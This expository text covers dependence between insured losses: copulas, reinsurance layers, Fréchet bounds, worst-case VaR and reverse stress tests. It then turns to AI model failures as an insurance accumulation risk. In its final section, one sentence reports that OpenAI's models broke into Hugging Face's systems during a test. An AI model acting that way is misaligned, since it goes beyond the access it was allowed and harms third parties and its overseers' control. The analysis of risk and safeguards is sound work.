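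Insurers can instead ask their supervisor to approve an internal model, which simulates the company's own losses and calculates the 0.5% Value-at-Risk from them. A year loss table can then capture a storm that causes both wind and flood damage. But the insurer chooses many of the assumptions itself and benefits if they lower its capital requirement, so the supervisor has to judge a model that may be hard to test.

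Some internal models also rely on correlations. PartnerRe's portfolio model in 2010 combined losses in three coastal regions of the United States with a Gaussian copula. Its correlations were 0.36 between the South-East and the North-East, 0.15 between the South-East and the South, and 0.02 between the North-East and the South. Zhao compared its results with losses taken directly from a commercial model's storms. PartnerRe's estimate of the loss exceeded by 0.5% of storms was 6% higher, and its average loss for the worst 0.1% of storms was 32% higher. Zhao suggests that the difference may reflect the experience of the firm's managers. The comparison also shows that a Gaussian copula can be the more cautious choice if its correlations are high enough.

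### Florida claims and North Atlantic storms

Evidence on whether perils reach their extremes together is scarce, and two of the studies in this section seem to disagree. Kousky and Cooke found that high wind claims and high flood claims in Florida tend to occur together. Zhao found that a Gaussian copula best described North Atlantic windstorm losses and that tail dependence was slight.

The Florida evidence comes from real claims, but the plot may exaggerate the link between wind and flood claims. The claims are in dollars and are not adjusted for the value of the insured property, so a populous county would tend to rank high for both perils even if different storms caused the claims. Kousky and Cooke also removed the points with no damage, so the plot leaves out every month when only one of the two perils struck a county.

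Zhao compared regions instead of perils, using about 8,000 simulated storms and PartnerRe's own portfolio. Most storms caused no loss in at least one region, which creates the same problem that discrete losses caused for copulas earlier. Zhao therefore fitted copulas only to storms that caused losses in both regions being compared. About one storm in eight caused losses in both the South-East and the North-East. Among these, the rank correlation between the two regions' losses was −0.34, meaning that storms that did more damage in one region tended to do less in the other.

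The Gumbel copula fitted badly because the dependence was negative, and the closest it can come to that is independence. The t copula can combine a negative correlation with joint extremes, but the version that fitted best had 264 degrees of freedom, which makes it almost identical to the Gaussian. The conditional probability of a joint extreme also fell towards zero in all three pairs of regions, although storms that hit the South-East and the South showed some clustering at high ranks.

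This is good evidence about the commercial model but much weaker evidence about the weather. Zhao points out that most such models describe dependence with linear correlations, which may be why a Gaussian copula fits their output so well. The method also failed when Zhao extended it from two regions to three. The average simulated loss was 28% too low, probably because dividing the storms into eight groups left some groups with too few storms.

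The two findings can both be right. A hurricane brings wind and water to the same place, so the two perils can be extreme together in one county. But it weakens over land or cooler water, so it rarely causes extreme losses in two distant regions. A reinsurer with wind contracts in Florida and New York may therefore be well diversified, while one with wind and flood contracts in Florida alone is not. However, the capital a reinsurer needs depends on its annual losses, and separate severe storms can hit both regions in an active season. Zhao's comparison covers losses within single storms, so it does not measure the risk of several storms in one year.

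### Why low correlation between layers can mislead

Excess-of-loss reinsurance covers losses above a threshold, and the band of losses it pays for is called a layer. A layer of 10 above 20 pays nothing on a loss of 15, 5 on a loss of 25 and its maximum of 10 on any loss of 30 or more. High layers pay nothing in most years, so the correlation between two of them is usually small, and a reinsurer might conclude that they are nearly independent.

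Mata (2003), in *Asymptotic Dependence of Reinsurance Aggregate Claim Amounts*, shows why this is a mistake. In her example, a reinsurer covers up to 10 of losses above 20 for one portfolio and up to 10 of losses above 30 for another. The same events affect both portfolios, with an average of one event a year. The chance that an event costs a portfolio more than x is (1 + x/10)⁻³, so 3.7% of events reach the first layer and 1.6% reach the second. The correlations in the table are Mata's, and the frequencies follow from her assumptions.

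| Relationship between the layers | Correlation | Both pay in the same year |
|---|---|---|
| No shared events | 0 | Once in 1,770 years |
| Shared events, independent loss sizes | 0.019 | Once in 900 years |
| Shared events, dependent loss sizes | 0.206 | Once in 200 years |
| Both layers cover the same portfolio | 0.761 | Once in 65 years |

A correlation of 0.019 would be impossible to detect in practice, but the two layers pay together about twice as often as they would with no shared events. In the third row, the correlation is only about 0.2, yet they pay together nearly nine times as often as independent layers would.

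The factor of two has a simple explanation. Suppose N events occur in a year and each has a small chance p of reaching either layer, independently of the other. There are N² ways to choose one event to hit the first layer and one to hit the second, including the same event twice. The chance that both layers pay is therefore about p² times the average of N². If the layers had no events in common, it would be p² times the square of the average of N. The ratio between the two is

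1 + (variance of N) / (mean of N)²

For a Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean, so the ratio is 2 with one event a year and 1.1 with ten. More shared events therefore bring the layers closer to independence, which Mata notes is the opposite of what most people would expect. The dependence comes from years with unusually many or few events, and the number of events varies less relative to its mean when events are frequent. Clustering raises the ratio, for example to 3 if the mean is one event a year but the variance is 2.

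When only the number of events is shared, the consequences are modest, because twice a tiny probability is still tiny. Mata's graphs show that the distribution of the reinsurer's total loss is then very close to the one for independent layers. Dependence between loss sizes is much more serious. As the reinsurer moves both layers higher in the third case, the correlation falls towards 0.125, but the frequency of joint payments relative to that for independent layers grows without limit. A reinsurer that watched only the correlation would think its diversification was improving.

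### Joint extremes and capped payouts

Tail dependence can also change who bears a loss. Assa studies parametric insurance, which pays according to a measured quantity, such as the lowest temperature of a season, instead of the customer's loss. The insurer can pay quickly because nobody has to inspect the damage. The contract caps the payment. In Assa's example, the average payment equals the average loss, so customers receive more than they lose in many moderately bad seasons and less than they lose in the worst ones. For a single region and a contract whose payment rises gradually with the frost, the shortfall overtakes the overpayment at a return period of about 60 to 90 years.

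Assa simulated frost in three regions and kept the correlation between them close to 0.3 while replacing the Gaussian copula with t copulas of increasing tail dependence. The chance that all three regions would have one of their coldest 5% of seasons at the same time rose from 0.17% to 0.73%, or from about one season in 590 to one in 137.

In those seasons the insurer owes large payments in all three regions at once. In the simulation, the value of the crops or property at risk varies independently between regions, so the customers' actual losses are not all large at the same time. The insurer's overpayments therefore grow at long return periods, and part of the extreme loss moves from the customers to the insurer, although the contracts and the correlation have hardly changed. Even with the strongest tail dependence, the customers' shortfall in a one-in-200 year is still larger than the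 insurer's overpayment.

Assa concludes that tail dependence, not correlation, determines this shift, but the simulated probabilities support only a weaker claim because correlation has the larger effect on them. If the three regions were independent, all three would have such a cold season together 0.0125% of the time. A correlation of 0.3 with a Gaussian copula multiplies that chance by about 14, and the strongest tail dependence multiplies it by a further four. An insurer that ignored correlation would therefore make a larger error than one that measured it correctly but ignored tail dependence. Assa also describes the shift as a hypothesis to test, since the regions and losses are simulated. Testing it would require records of both payments and actual losses for the same customers over many severe seasons. Parametric insurers seldom collect such records because their contracts do not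 require them to measure losses.

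## Limits on joint loss when dependence is unknown

Insurers often know fairly well how much each peril costs on its own but have almost no evidence of how often the worst losses coincide. Statisticians call this dependence uncertainty. An insurer in this position can choose a copula, which may be wrong. It can also calculate the best and worst results that any copula could give, or look for the combinations of events that would ruin it.

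### How little the records show

Suppose two perils each cause an extreme loss once in 100 years on average. The chance that a 50-year record contains no joint extreme losses is about 60% if the extremes always coincide and 99.5% if they are independent. Seeing none therefore favours independence by a factor of only 1.6. An extreme loss from one peril alone would rule out perfect dependence, but it would not rule out a link that makes the extremes coincide half the time.

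A single unusual year can also distort estimates of the dependence between ordinary losses. *Tail Risk, Systemic Risk and Copulas* (Staudt, 2010) examined 23 years of Texas loss ratios for several lines of insurance. The correlation between general liability and commercial property insurance was −0.10. A rank-based estimate, which one outlying year affects much less, implied a correlation of about 0.25.

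Bernard and Vanduffel (2015), in *Risk Aggregation and Diversification*, point out that the data always stop at some level of loss, so the choice of model for tail dependence is partly arbitrary. They cite two credit risk models that agree on every default probability, loss after default and correlation, but use different copulas. For a typical loan portfolio, the models' estimates of Value-at-Risk (VaR) at the 99.5% level can differ by a factor of 15.

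### Fréchet bounds

Some limits hold for any kind of dependence. If events A and B have probabilities p and q, then

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(p, q)

These are the Fréchet bounds. The two events cannot happen together more often than the rarer one happens, which gives the upper bound. The lower bound is zero unless p and q add up to more than 1, in which case the events must overlap.

If the dependence between two events is unknown and each has a probability of 1%, the probability that both happen can be anywhere from 0 to 1%. If they are independent, it is 0.01%, so an analyst who wrongly assumes independence could understate the joint probability by a factor of 100. For events with a probability of 0.1%, the factor could be 1,000. As events become rarer, the possible relative error grows and becomes harder to detect.

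The probability that at least one of the two 1% events happens lies between 1% and 2%, and independence gives 1.99%. Assuming independence is therefore close to the worst case for someone whom either event would ruin, but it can greatly understate the risk for someone who could survive either event but not both. Knowing that the dependence is positive helps little, because it only raises the lower bound on the joint probability from 0 to 0.01%.

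### Why the worst VaR can exceed the sum

The same reasoning gives bounds on the size of a total loss. Suppose two losses each exceed x with probability (1 + x)⁻². Each has a 99% VaR of 9, since (1 + 9)⁻² is 1%. If the losses always rise and fall together, the VaR of the total is 9 + 9 = 18. Under other forms of dependence it can be as high as 26.3, although many people assume that 18 is the maximum.

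In the worst arrangement, the worst 1% of years for both risks coincide, but within those years, the larger one loss is, the smaller the other is. The total is lowest when both losses are about 13.1, the level that each exceeds with probability 0.5%, so it is at least 26.3 in every one of those years. No arrangement can do worse, because the total can exceed 26.3 only if at least one loss exceeds half of that, which has a probability of at most 0.5% + 0.5% = 1%.

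If the losses rise together instead, totals in the worst 1% of years range from just above 18 to far larger amounts. VaR depends on the smallest of these totals, so moving very large losses into the milder of these years raises it.

| Dependence between the two losses | 99% VaR of the total |
|---|---|
| Most favourable | 9 |
| Independent | 14.1 |
| Always rise and fall together | 18 |
| Least favourable | 26.3 |

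The worst arrangement at one confidence level is not the worst at others. At 99.9%, the crossed arrangement gives a VaR of 53, compared with 61 for losses that rise together.

It also has no upper tail dependence, because the largest losses never coincide. A tail-dependence coefficient of zero therefore does not rule out the worst VaR, and neither does a low correlation, as *An Academic Response to Basel 3.5* (2014), a critique of proposed banking rules, explains. This VaR depends only on the worst 1% of years, so the dependence in the other 99% can be chosen to make the overall correlation zero. Actuarial Review's *The Re-Arrangement Algorithm* describes the usual practice of choosing rough correlations, often multiples of 0.25, and then raising them to test the result. Even with perfect positive dependence, this test reaches only the sum of the separate VaRs.

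The worst case is simpler for expected shortfall, which here is the average loss over the worst 1% of years. Each loss in the example has an expected shortfall of 19, so that of the total cannot exceed 38. This is because neither loss can average more over the total's worst 1% of years than over its own worst 1%. The total reaches this limit when the losses rise together. It also reaches it in the crossed arrangement, which only changes which large losses fall in the same year.

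The range of possible values can also be narrower for expected shortfall than for VaR. *An Academic Response to Basel 3.5* gives both ranges at the 99.9% level for eight losses with the distribution used above. VaR can be from 31 to 465, although the sum of the separate VaRs is 245. Expected shortfall can be from 178 to 498. Embrechts and Wang show that VaR generally has the wider range in large portfolios.

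### The rearrangement algorithm

With more than two risks, we can no longer pair the largest loss on each with the smallest on all the others. *Model uncertainty and VaR aggregation* (Embrechts, Puccetti and Rüschendorf, 2013) introduced a numerical method for this problem, the rearrangement algorithm, which estimates the worst 99% VaR as follows.

1. Represent the worst 1% of each risk's distribution by a column of equally likely losses. Each row of the table is then one possible bad year.
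2. For each row, add up the losses in every column except the first.
3. Reorder the first column so that its largest loss is in the row with the smallest of these sums, its second-largest loss is in the row with the second-smallest sum, and so on.
4. Do the same for each of the other columns, then start again with the first.
5. Stop when the smallest row total no longer rises by more than a chosen amount. That total is the estimate of the worst VaR.

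Suppose risks A, B and C each have a 99% VaR of $10 million, and three losses represent the worst 1% of each distribution. The table gives the losses for A, B and C, in that order, in millions of dollars.

| Start | After reordering A | After reordering B | After reordering C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 20 + 10 + 10 = 40 | 20 + 14 + 10 = 44 | 20 + 14 + 16 = 50 |
| 12 + 14 + 16 = 42 | 12 + 14 + 16 = 42 | 12 + 24 + 16 = 52 | 12 + 24 + 10 = 46 |
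| 20 + 24 + 30 = 74 | 10 + 24 + 30 = 64 | 10 + 10 + 30 = 50 | 10 + 10 + 30 = 50 |

The smallest total rises from 30 to 46, and another pass through the columns changes nothing. To find the lowest possible VaR, the analyst applies the same reordering to the other 99% of each distribution and takes the largest row total.

Real calculations use thousands of rows. Aas and Puccetti (2014), in *Bounds on total economic capital*, tested the algorithm on six identical risks, for which the exact answer is known. With 10,000 rows, the error was less than 0.01% and the calculation took under half a second. The algorithm always stops, but it can stop before reaching the worst arrangement, so it is sensible to run it from several random starting orders. *The Rearrangement Algorithm project*, a website for its users, lists a proof of convergence as an open problem.

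### When the bounds help

Aas and Puccetti applied the algorithm to DNB, Norway's largest bank, which faced six types of risk: credit, market, operational, business and two from its life insurance company. DNB set its capital at the 99.97% VaR because it wanted an AA credit rating. It had no data to estimate the dependence between these risks, so it used expert opinion to choose a t copula with six degrees of freedom.

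| Dependence between DNB's risks | 99.97% VaR, billion kroner |
|---|---|
| Most favourable | 62.2 |
| Independent | 66.2 |
| DNB's t copula | 77.9 |
| Always rise and fall together | 93.8 |
| Least favourable | 105.9 |

DNB's model put the bank's total VaR 15.9 billion kroner below the sum of the separate VaRs, but this reduction depended on the experts' choice of copula. In the worst case, the bank would need 36% more capital than its model indicated.

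DNB's highest figure is 1.7 times its lowest, compared with a ratio of 15 for the eight identical losses. DNB's range is narrow because credit risk alone had a VaR of 61.9 billion kroner, about two-thirds of the sum. The bounds are therefore closest together when one risk dominates, which is also when diversification matters least. Bernard and Vanduffel think that bounds computed without any information about dependence are typically too wide to be useful in practice.

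Another objection is that the worst arrangement is contrived, because large losses would have to avoid one another in exactly the way that raises VaR at the level the analyst happened to choose. Actuarial Review replies that the arrangement mostly combines moderately severe losses, as investors experienced in the financial crisis. The comparison is loose, because most risky assets fell together in 2008, which is closer to the case in which losses add up.

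The bounds are still a useful check on claims about diversification. *An Academic Response to Basel 3.5* notes that banks often added up their separate VaRs for operational risk and deducted 10% to 30% for diversification. For the eight losses, this would give capital of roughly 170 to 220, compared with a worst case of 465. A bank that claims the deduction should be able to explain why its losses are unlikely to occur together.

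Knowing what causes the losses can narrow the range. Suppose extreme wind damage and extreme flood damage each have a probability of 1% a year. The probability of both in one storm is then between 0 and 1%. If only hurricanes cause extreme wind damage, and hurricanes cause 30% of extreme floods, the upper bound falls to 0.3%. If at least half of the hurricanes that cause extreme floods also bring extreme wind, the lower bound rises to 0.15%. Calculating these bounds doesn't require a copula, and meteorologists can check each step separately.

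Evidence that losses are strongly linked can even lower the worst VaR. Bernard and Vanduffel mention a large reinsurer whose failure would cause losses for all the insurers that depend on it. In the two-loss example, if the worst 1% of both losses always occurred together and in the same order of size, the VaR of the total would be exactly 18. This is higher than the lowest VaR possible before, but the crossed arrangement that gave 26.3 would be impossible.

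Knowing the variance of the total also tightens the limit if the variance is small. For a given mean and standard deviation, the 99.5% VaR cannot exceed the mean plus 14.1 standard deviations. For the pool of 100 independent risks described at the beginning, where each member's share has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, the limit is 52, compared with 100 if nothing is known about the dependence. For the correlated pool, with a standard deviation of 13.7, the limit is 203, which is useless because no member can lose more than 100. The variance is also hard to estimate from a record that happens to contain no disasters.

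Bernard and Vanduffel developed a more general method in which the analyst trusts a fitted model where there are plenty of data and allows any dependence elsewhere. This can narrow the bounds considerably, but at very high confidence levels the range of possible VaR values may stay wide even if the model is almost entirely right. A 99.97% VaR depends on how losses combine in the worst 0.03% of outcomes, and a model that is reliable for the other 99.97% may contain no information about that. Bernard and Vanduffel therefore advise caution about basing regulation on VaR at such levels.

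### Stress tests and reverse stress tests

A stress test calculates the loss from a specified set of events, so it does not need a joint distribution. Lloyd's has used such tests since the 1990s. Its Realistic Disaster Scenarios include two hurricanes that strike the US Atlantic coast in quick succession, which could exhaust reinsurance that would have been enough for either one alone. Each syndicate estimates what it would pay, before and after reinsurance, and Lloyd's can then add up the losses across the market.

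In a reverse stress test, a firm assumes that it has failed and works out what could have caused the failure. In 2009 the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, introduced a requirement for banks and insurers to carry out these tests. Firms had to identify circumstances that would make their business plans unviable. The regulator warned that a plan could become unviable well before the firm ran out of capital, if other companies lost confidence in the firm and refused to deal with it. AIG's shortage of cash in 2008 had shown how quickly this can happen.

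Suppose an insurer has $120 million to absorb losses and wants at most a 0.5% chance of ruin in a year. It has identified three dangers.

| Event | Annual probability | Loss, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme wind damage | 1% | 70 |
| Extreme flood damage | 1% | 55 |
| Failure of its main reinsurer | 0.2% | 45 |

The insurer would be ruined only if it suffered both wind and flood damage, which together would cost $125 million. Either one alone would not ruin it, even if the reinsurer also failed. By the Fréchet bound, the probability of ruin could be as high as 1%, twice the target. If wind and flood damage were independent, it would be 0.01%.

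If the insurer reduces its flood exposure to $45 million, wind and flood damage together cost $115 million and it survives. It would then be ruined only if all three events happened together, which has a probability of at most 0.2%. The insurer therefore meets its target however the events depend on each other, even if its reinsurer fails only in years with severe hurricanes. It does not have to estimate a correlation or choose a copula, but it does rely on the three probabilities and the three losses.

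Those estimates can be badly wrong. *An Academic Response to Basel 3.5* quotes a former employee of the British bank HBOS, who described asking an outside adviser how often a particular event might happen. The adviser said once in 100,000 years. The bank thought this too rare and submitted a figure of once in 10,000 years, and the event happened a year and a half later.

Both kinds of test also leave out whatever nobody thought of. A pandemic scenario that counted only deaths and hospital treatment would have missed the claims from closed restaurants and postponed events in 2020. A reverse stress test could have led an insurer to ask what would make all its event policies pay at once, but only if the insurer had considered that those policies could ruin it. Managers may also stop looking once they find a combination that seems too unlikely to worry about.

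Firms can also prepare too narrowly for prescribed scenarios. If a regulator asks about a hurricane in Miami, an insurer can buy reinsurance for Miami and move its exposure to Tampa, which the test does not cover. When every insurer faces the same scenario, many may make the same move, and a hurricane in Tampa would then cause them all losses at once.

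## AI failures as an accumulation risk for insurers

An insurer that covers tax advisers, wholesalers and lenders in several countries may be less diversified than it looks if many of these customers use the same AI model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies train large general-purpose systems called foundation models. Thousands of other firms build these models into their own software, much of which runs on the same few cloud services. A fault at one provider can therefore cause losses at firms that share no customers, location or other suppliers.

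The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re published *Smart Systems, Blind Spots*, a report by Hill and Pocock, in March 2026. According to The Royal Gazette's *insurers struggling to keep up with spread of AI risks*, the report warns that a critical flaw in one widely used AI model could trigger claims from thousands of unrelated policyholders at once, and that these claims would not be confined to one area like those from a traditional catastrophe. An insurer can use a map of its policies to limit its hurricane losses. To limit its AI losses in the same way, it would need to know which models each customer uses, including those inside software bought from other companies.

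### From one faulty update to three kinds of policy

Suppose a provider updates its model, and the new version sometimes swaps the day and the month, turning a deadline of 5 April into 4 May. The provider finds the fault six weeks later.

Tax advisers who rely on the model file returns late. Their clients pay penalties and demand reimbursement from the advisers. The advisers then claim on their professional liability insurance, which covers negligent work. A wholesaler ships orders a month late, loses income while it repairs its ordering system, and claims on its cyber policy. A listed lender overlooks late loan payments and overstates its profits. When it corrects its accounts, its share price falls and shareholders sue the directors, who claim on their directors' and officers' (D&O) policy.

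These firms and their insurers could recover little from the provider. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A tax adviser who paid OpenAI $20,000 in that period and owes clients $3 million would recover at most $20,000.

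The insurers might not pay every claim either. Insurance Portal reports that, in Gallagher Re's view, cyber policies cover attacks in which criminals use AI, but generally not a company's liability for its AI's mistakes. The wholesaler's claim would depend on whether its policy covers system failures without an attack, and whether a system that runs normally but gives wrong answers counts as having failed.

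On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. The law firm Reed Smith noted that the outage could affect several lines of business: cyber policies through lost income, general liability policies through lawsuits, and D&O policies through government investigations.

### One large loss or thousands of linked ones

Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that insurers could absorb a very large AI loss at one company, but not an AI provider's mistake "that ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". Much of the difference comes from policy limits. If each policy has a limit of $50 million, a disaster at one customer can cost the insurer at most $50 million. But 1,000 claims of $5 million each cost $5 billion, even though each claim is far below the limit.

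The effect on capital depends on how often providers make such mistakes. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million AI claim in a year, independently of the others. The same model is used by 3,000 of these firms, and a faulty update to it makes an extra 20% of them claim. The premium in the table covers the average loss plus a 10% return on capital. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

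| Faulty update occurs | Average loss | 0.5% VaR | Capital | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100 | 126 | 26 | 103 |
| Once in 500 years | 101 | 127 | 26 | 104 |
| Once in 100 years | 106 | 700 | 594 | 165 |
| Once in 50 years | 112 | 716 | 604 | 172 |

A fault that occurs once in 50 years adds 12% to the average loss but raises the capital requirement more than twentyfold. A fault that occurs once in 500 years hardly changes the requirement, because it is too rare to affect the one-in-200-year loss much. It does, however, raise expected shortfall over the worst 1% of years from $127 million to $242 million. Companies have used foundation models widely for only a few years, so no insurer has enough history to tell which row is closest to the truth.

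### Exclusions, silence and new cover

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related damage from ordinary policies. CSIS cites an April 2026 report by *The Information* that American state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests for such exclusions. More than 60 insurance groups have filed requests, mostly using three standard forms that became available in January 2026. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, explains that the standard wording lets insurers write general liability policies that exclude injury, property damage and advertising claims arising from generative AI.

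The insurer W. R. Berkley proposed a much broader exclusion, for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A customer could then lose cover merely because a claimant alleged that AI played a part. Insurers may not use an exclusion even after regulators approve it, and AIG has said it has no current plans to apply the one it filed. Verisk, whose subsidiary writes the standard forms, confirmed in July 2026 that it was working on exclusions for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as moving money with little human supervision.

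Exclusions reduce an insurer's accumulation by leaving losses with its customers, as they did after the pandemic. Many older policies neither explicitly include nor exclude AI, which insurers call silent cover. The same problem arose with cyberattacks. In July 2019, Lloyd's set its market a deadline for stating in each policy whether cyberattacks were covered, according to Regulation Tomorrow. CSIS wants regulators to set a similar deadline for AI.

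The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in silent cover. If that is roughly right, an insurer that added up only its AI policies would miss most of its accumulation.

A small market for explicit AI cover has also developed.

| Seller | Available since | Cover |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | 2018 | Pays if a model performs below an agreed standard |
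| AXA XL | October 2024 | Addition to cyber policies for firms that develop or deploy their own generative models |
| Armilla | April 2025 | AI mistakes and underperformance, up to $25 million |
| AIUC | July 2025 | Failures of AI agents, up to $50 million |
| Testudo | January 2026 | Lawsuits over generative AI |

AXA XL's addition does not cover firms that only use a service such as ChatGPT. Insurance limits are also small for the companies that develop AI models. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case.

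*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Of the combinations where public material took a position or left cover ambiguous, 53% appeared to be covered, 20% appeared to be excluded and the rest were ambiguous. CSIS reproduces a table from *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) that shows much less cover, with 90 of 112 combinations of AI risk and insurance line excluded. That table includes only eight main lines of corporate insurance, whereas Leung and colleagues include specialist AI products and often rely on marketing material. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers the combined losses from one provider's failure.

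### How far the hurricane comparison goes

Leung and colleagues argue that a model failure, unlike a hurricane or a pandemic, has no external trigger and no obvious scale of severity. Insurers can identify a storm by its name and relate its wind speed to their losses.

The argument about triggers is weak because neither insurers nor their customers control a provider's updates, and Leung and colleagues themselves treat the timing of failures as random. The pandemic is also a poor example of a peril that conventional reinsurance can handle, since reinsurers excluded it from many contracts within a year.

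The lack of a severity scale matters more, though mainly when a model gives wrong answers. Insurers can measure an outage in hours, but a fault like the one with dates might affect only some tasks, go unnoticed for weeks and lead to lawsuits years later.

Analysts estimated the cost of the CrowdStrike outage within about two weeks.

| Source of estimate | Date in 2024 | Losses included | Estimate |
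|---|---|---|---|
| Parametrix | July | Fortune 500 companies except Microsoft, total | $5.4 billion |
| Parametrix | July | The same companies, insured part | $0.54–1.08 billion |
| CyberCube | 25 July | Insured losses worldwide | $0.4–1.5 billion |
| Guy Carpenter | By 3 August | Insured losses | $0.3–1 billion |

The first two estimates come from Parametrix's *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024). Insurance Journal's *Insured Losses From CrowdStrike Outage Could Reach $1.5B, CyberCube Says* (2024) reports the third, and Fortune (2024) the last. CyberCube thought the outage might be the largest single cyber insurance loss, but said it was far smaller than the disasters for which leading insurers held capital. According to Claims Journal's *Fortune 500’s Insured Losses for CrowdStrike Could Reach $1 Billion* (2024), Parametrix said insurance covered only part of the losses because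 policy limits were low and many companies had agreed to bear a large first part of any loss themselves. All these figures are early estimates, not totals of claims paid.

The outcomes of other software failures have varied widely. In the SolarWinds compromise of 2020, which Leung and colleagues consider the closest parallel, up to 18,000 customers installed a malicious update. The White House later said that the attackers had broken into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies, so most of those customers did not suffer a serious intrusion. But the NotPetya attack of 2017, which also spread through a software update, led to a dispute of roughly $1.4 billion between the drug company Merck and its insurers. That sum is nearly as large as CyberCube's highest estimate of all insured losses from the CrowdStrike failure.

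The evidence on cloud outages is thinner. *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* (Rosanes, 2026) puts losses from a technology provider's outage in November 2025 at $5 billion to $15 billion. The article attributes this range to unnamed "industry assessments" and does not separate out insured losses, so the figure deserves little weight.

These cases suggest that insurers already face the kind of accumulation that a model outage would cause. They are less useful for estimating the losses if a model kept working and thousands of firms acted on its mistakes.

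Investors' capital can cover the largest possible linked loss, as it does for other catastrophes, so premiums don't have to cover it in full. This answers Leung and colleagues' further argument that no customer would pay a premium that did. In the example with 10,000 firms, a fault that occurs once in 50 years raises the premium by about two-thirds, which is expensive but not impossible. Persuading investors to supply $604 million of capital may be harder, because nobody can say how often the fault will occur.

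### Claims so far, and the scenarios

The known AI losses mostly had separate causes. A Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812 after its chatbot misled a passenger, and the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to criminals who used deepfake video. The number of American lawsuits involving generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to Testudo, but from a low base, and many lawsuits never become insurance claims. None of these examples involved one faulty model causing claims from many insured firms at once.

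A list of each model's users would still leave out some of the companies that the model could harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test, although the two companies had no contract at the time, CSIS reports. An insurer that had asked Hugging Face which models it used would not have found this exposure.

AIUC's July 2026 report describes a severe AI event that causes about $100 billion in direct losses. Rosanes notes that this is a scenario, not a forecast. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some people in the industry consider AIUC's warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products.

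Many of the main sources have a commercial or policy interest in this risk. AIUC insures and certifies AI agents. Testudo, which sells AI liability cover, helped to produce Gallagher Re's March report, and Gallagher Re offers to analyse clients' accumulation. Aon arranged OpenAI's insurance. Fathom, which funded the CSIS paper, developed the model of independent AI verification that the paper recommends. Their warnings may still be right, but there are no public claims records to check them against.

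### Limits, second suppliers and a federal backstop

Gallagher Re advises reinsurers to build aggregation limits, which cap total payments for one shared cause. If the insurer in the example paid at most $200 million for any one faulty update, its one-in-200-year loss would fall from about $700 million to about $300 million. It could rely on that cap without estimating how strongly the claims depend on one another. But if one update led 600 customers to claim $1 million each, they would each receive only a third of their claim. The insurer would also need to define clearly what counts as one event, or it could face the same disputes that reinsurers had over lockdowns.

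Insurers could instead spread their customers across providers. Parametrix found that software companies suffered less from the CrowdStrike outage and suggested that insurers include industries that rely on different service providers. A customer can also keep a second model in reserve. This helps in an outage, but not if nobody notices that the first model's answers are wrong. Different models may also share faults. Rosanes reports Gallagher Re's concern that developers who aim for high scores on the same tests may make their models more alike.

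Catastrophe bonds could bring in outside capital, but investors would need a trigger they could verify. Leung and colleagues warn that triggers such as a provider's outage or withdrawal of a model may not match insured losses. A bond that paid after a 12-hour outage would pay nothing for the fault with dates, because the model never went offline.

CSIS proposes a federal backstop for losses too large for private insurers, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers nuclear accidents. Insurers or AI companies would cover the first losses, an industry-funded pool would cover the next layer, and the government would cover losses beyond that. AIUC's report suggests about $500 million for the first layer and a pool in the low tens of billions. With a $500 million first layer and a $20 billion pool, a $30 billion catastrophe would cost the government $9.5 billion.

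CSIS wants Congress to prepare the scheme but to set its size only after a national database has collected evidence on AI incidents. Companies could report many of these incidents anonymously. The database would show how often individual systems fail, but analysts could detect dependence between failures only if the reports also recorded the model and version, which would help them recognise a shared cause.

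The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about AI's insurability would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Existing policies already pay some claims, and Abraham and Sharkey expect a specialist market to grow as it did for cyber insurance. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. But a guarantee can do harm even if it never pays out, because insurers that expect the government to bear the largest losses have less reason to find out which models their customers use. AIUC's report cites evidence that the federal terrorism scheme has encouraged this kind of carelessness, which is why CSIS would have private money cover losses first.

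Congress would also have to define an AI catastrophe in advance. Price-Anderson covers roughly 100 commercial reactors at known sites, but a model failure could affect thousands of firms in different industries. Merck's dispute with its insurers over whether NotPetya counted as an act of war ended only in January 2024, more than six years after the attack. After the fault with dates, an official would have to decide whether late tax returns, lost orders and a shareholder lawsuit a year later all belonged to the same catastrophe.

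## Choosing defences against AI threats that may coincide

Insurance helps pay for an AI failure after it happens. Governments and AI companies also have to decide how much to spend on preventing failures and attacks, and which ones to prevent. A tailored defence, such as a vaccine stockpile for outbreaks, reduces harm from one kind of threat. A broad defence, such as better protection against the theft of powerful AI models, reduces harm from several kinds. Planners can also add response capacity, which is the people, money and equipment for dealing with incidents after they begin. How well each option works depends partly on what would make severe incidents coincide.

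### Three kinds of dependence

Threats can arrive together, defences can fail together, and incidents can draw on the same limited response capacity. All three problems have counterparts in finance and insurance.

Threats arrive together when a common factor makes several of them more likely in the same period. Falling house prices made mortgage defaults more likely across the United States, and a severe hurricane can cause both wind and flood damage. The release of an AI model that helps both hackers and people trying to make biological weapons could make cyberattacks and biological attacks more likely.

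Defences fail together when they share a weakness. Banks with similar portfolios share one, and so do insurers that license the same catastrophe model. Two companies that guard their networks with software built on the same AI model could miss the same attack.

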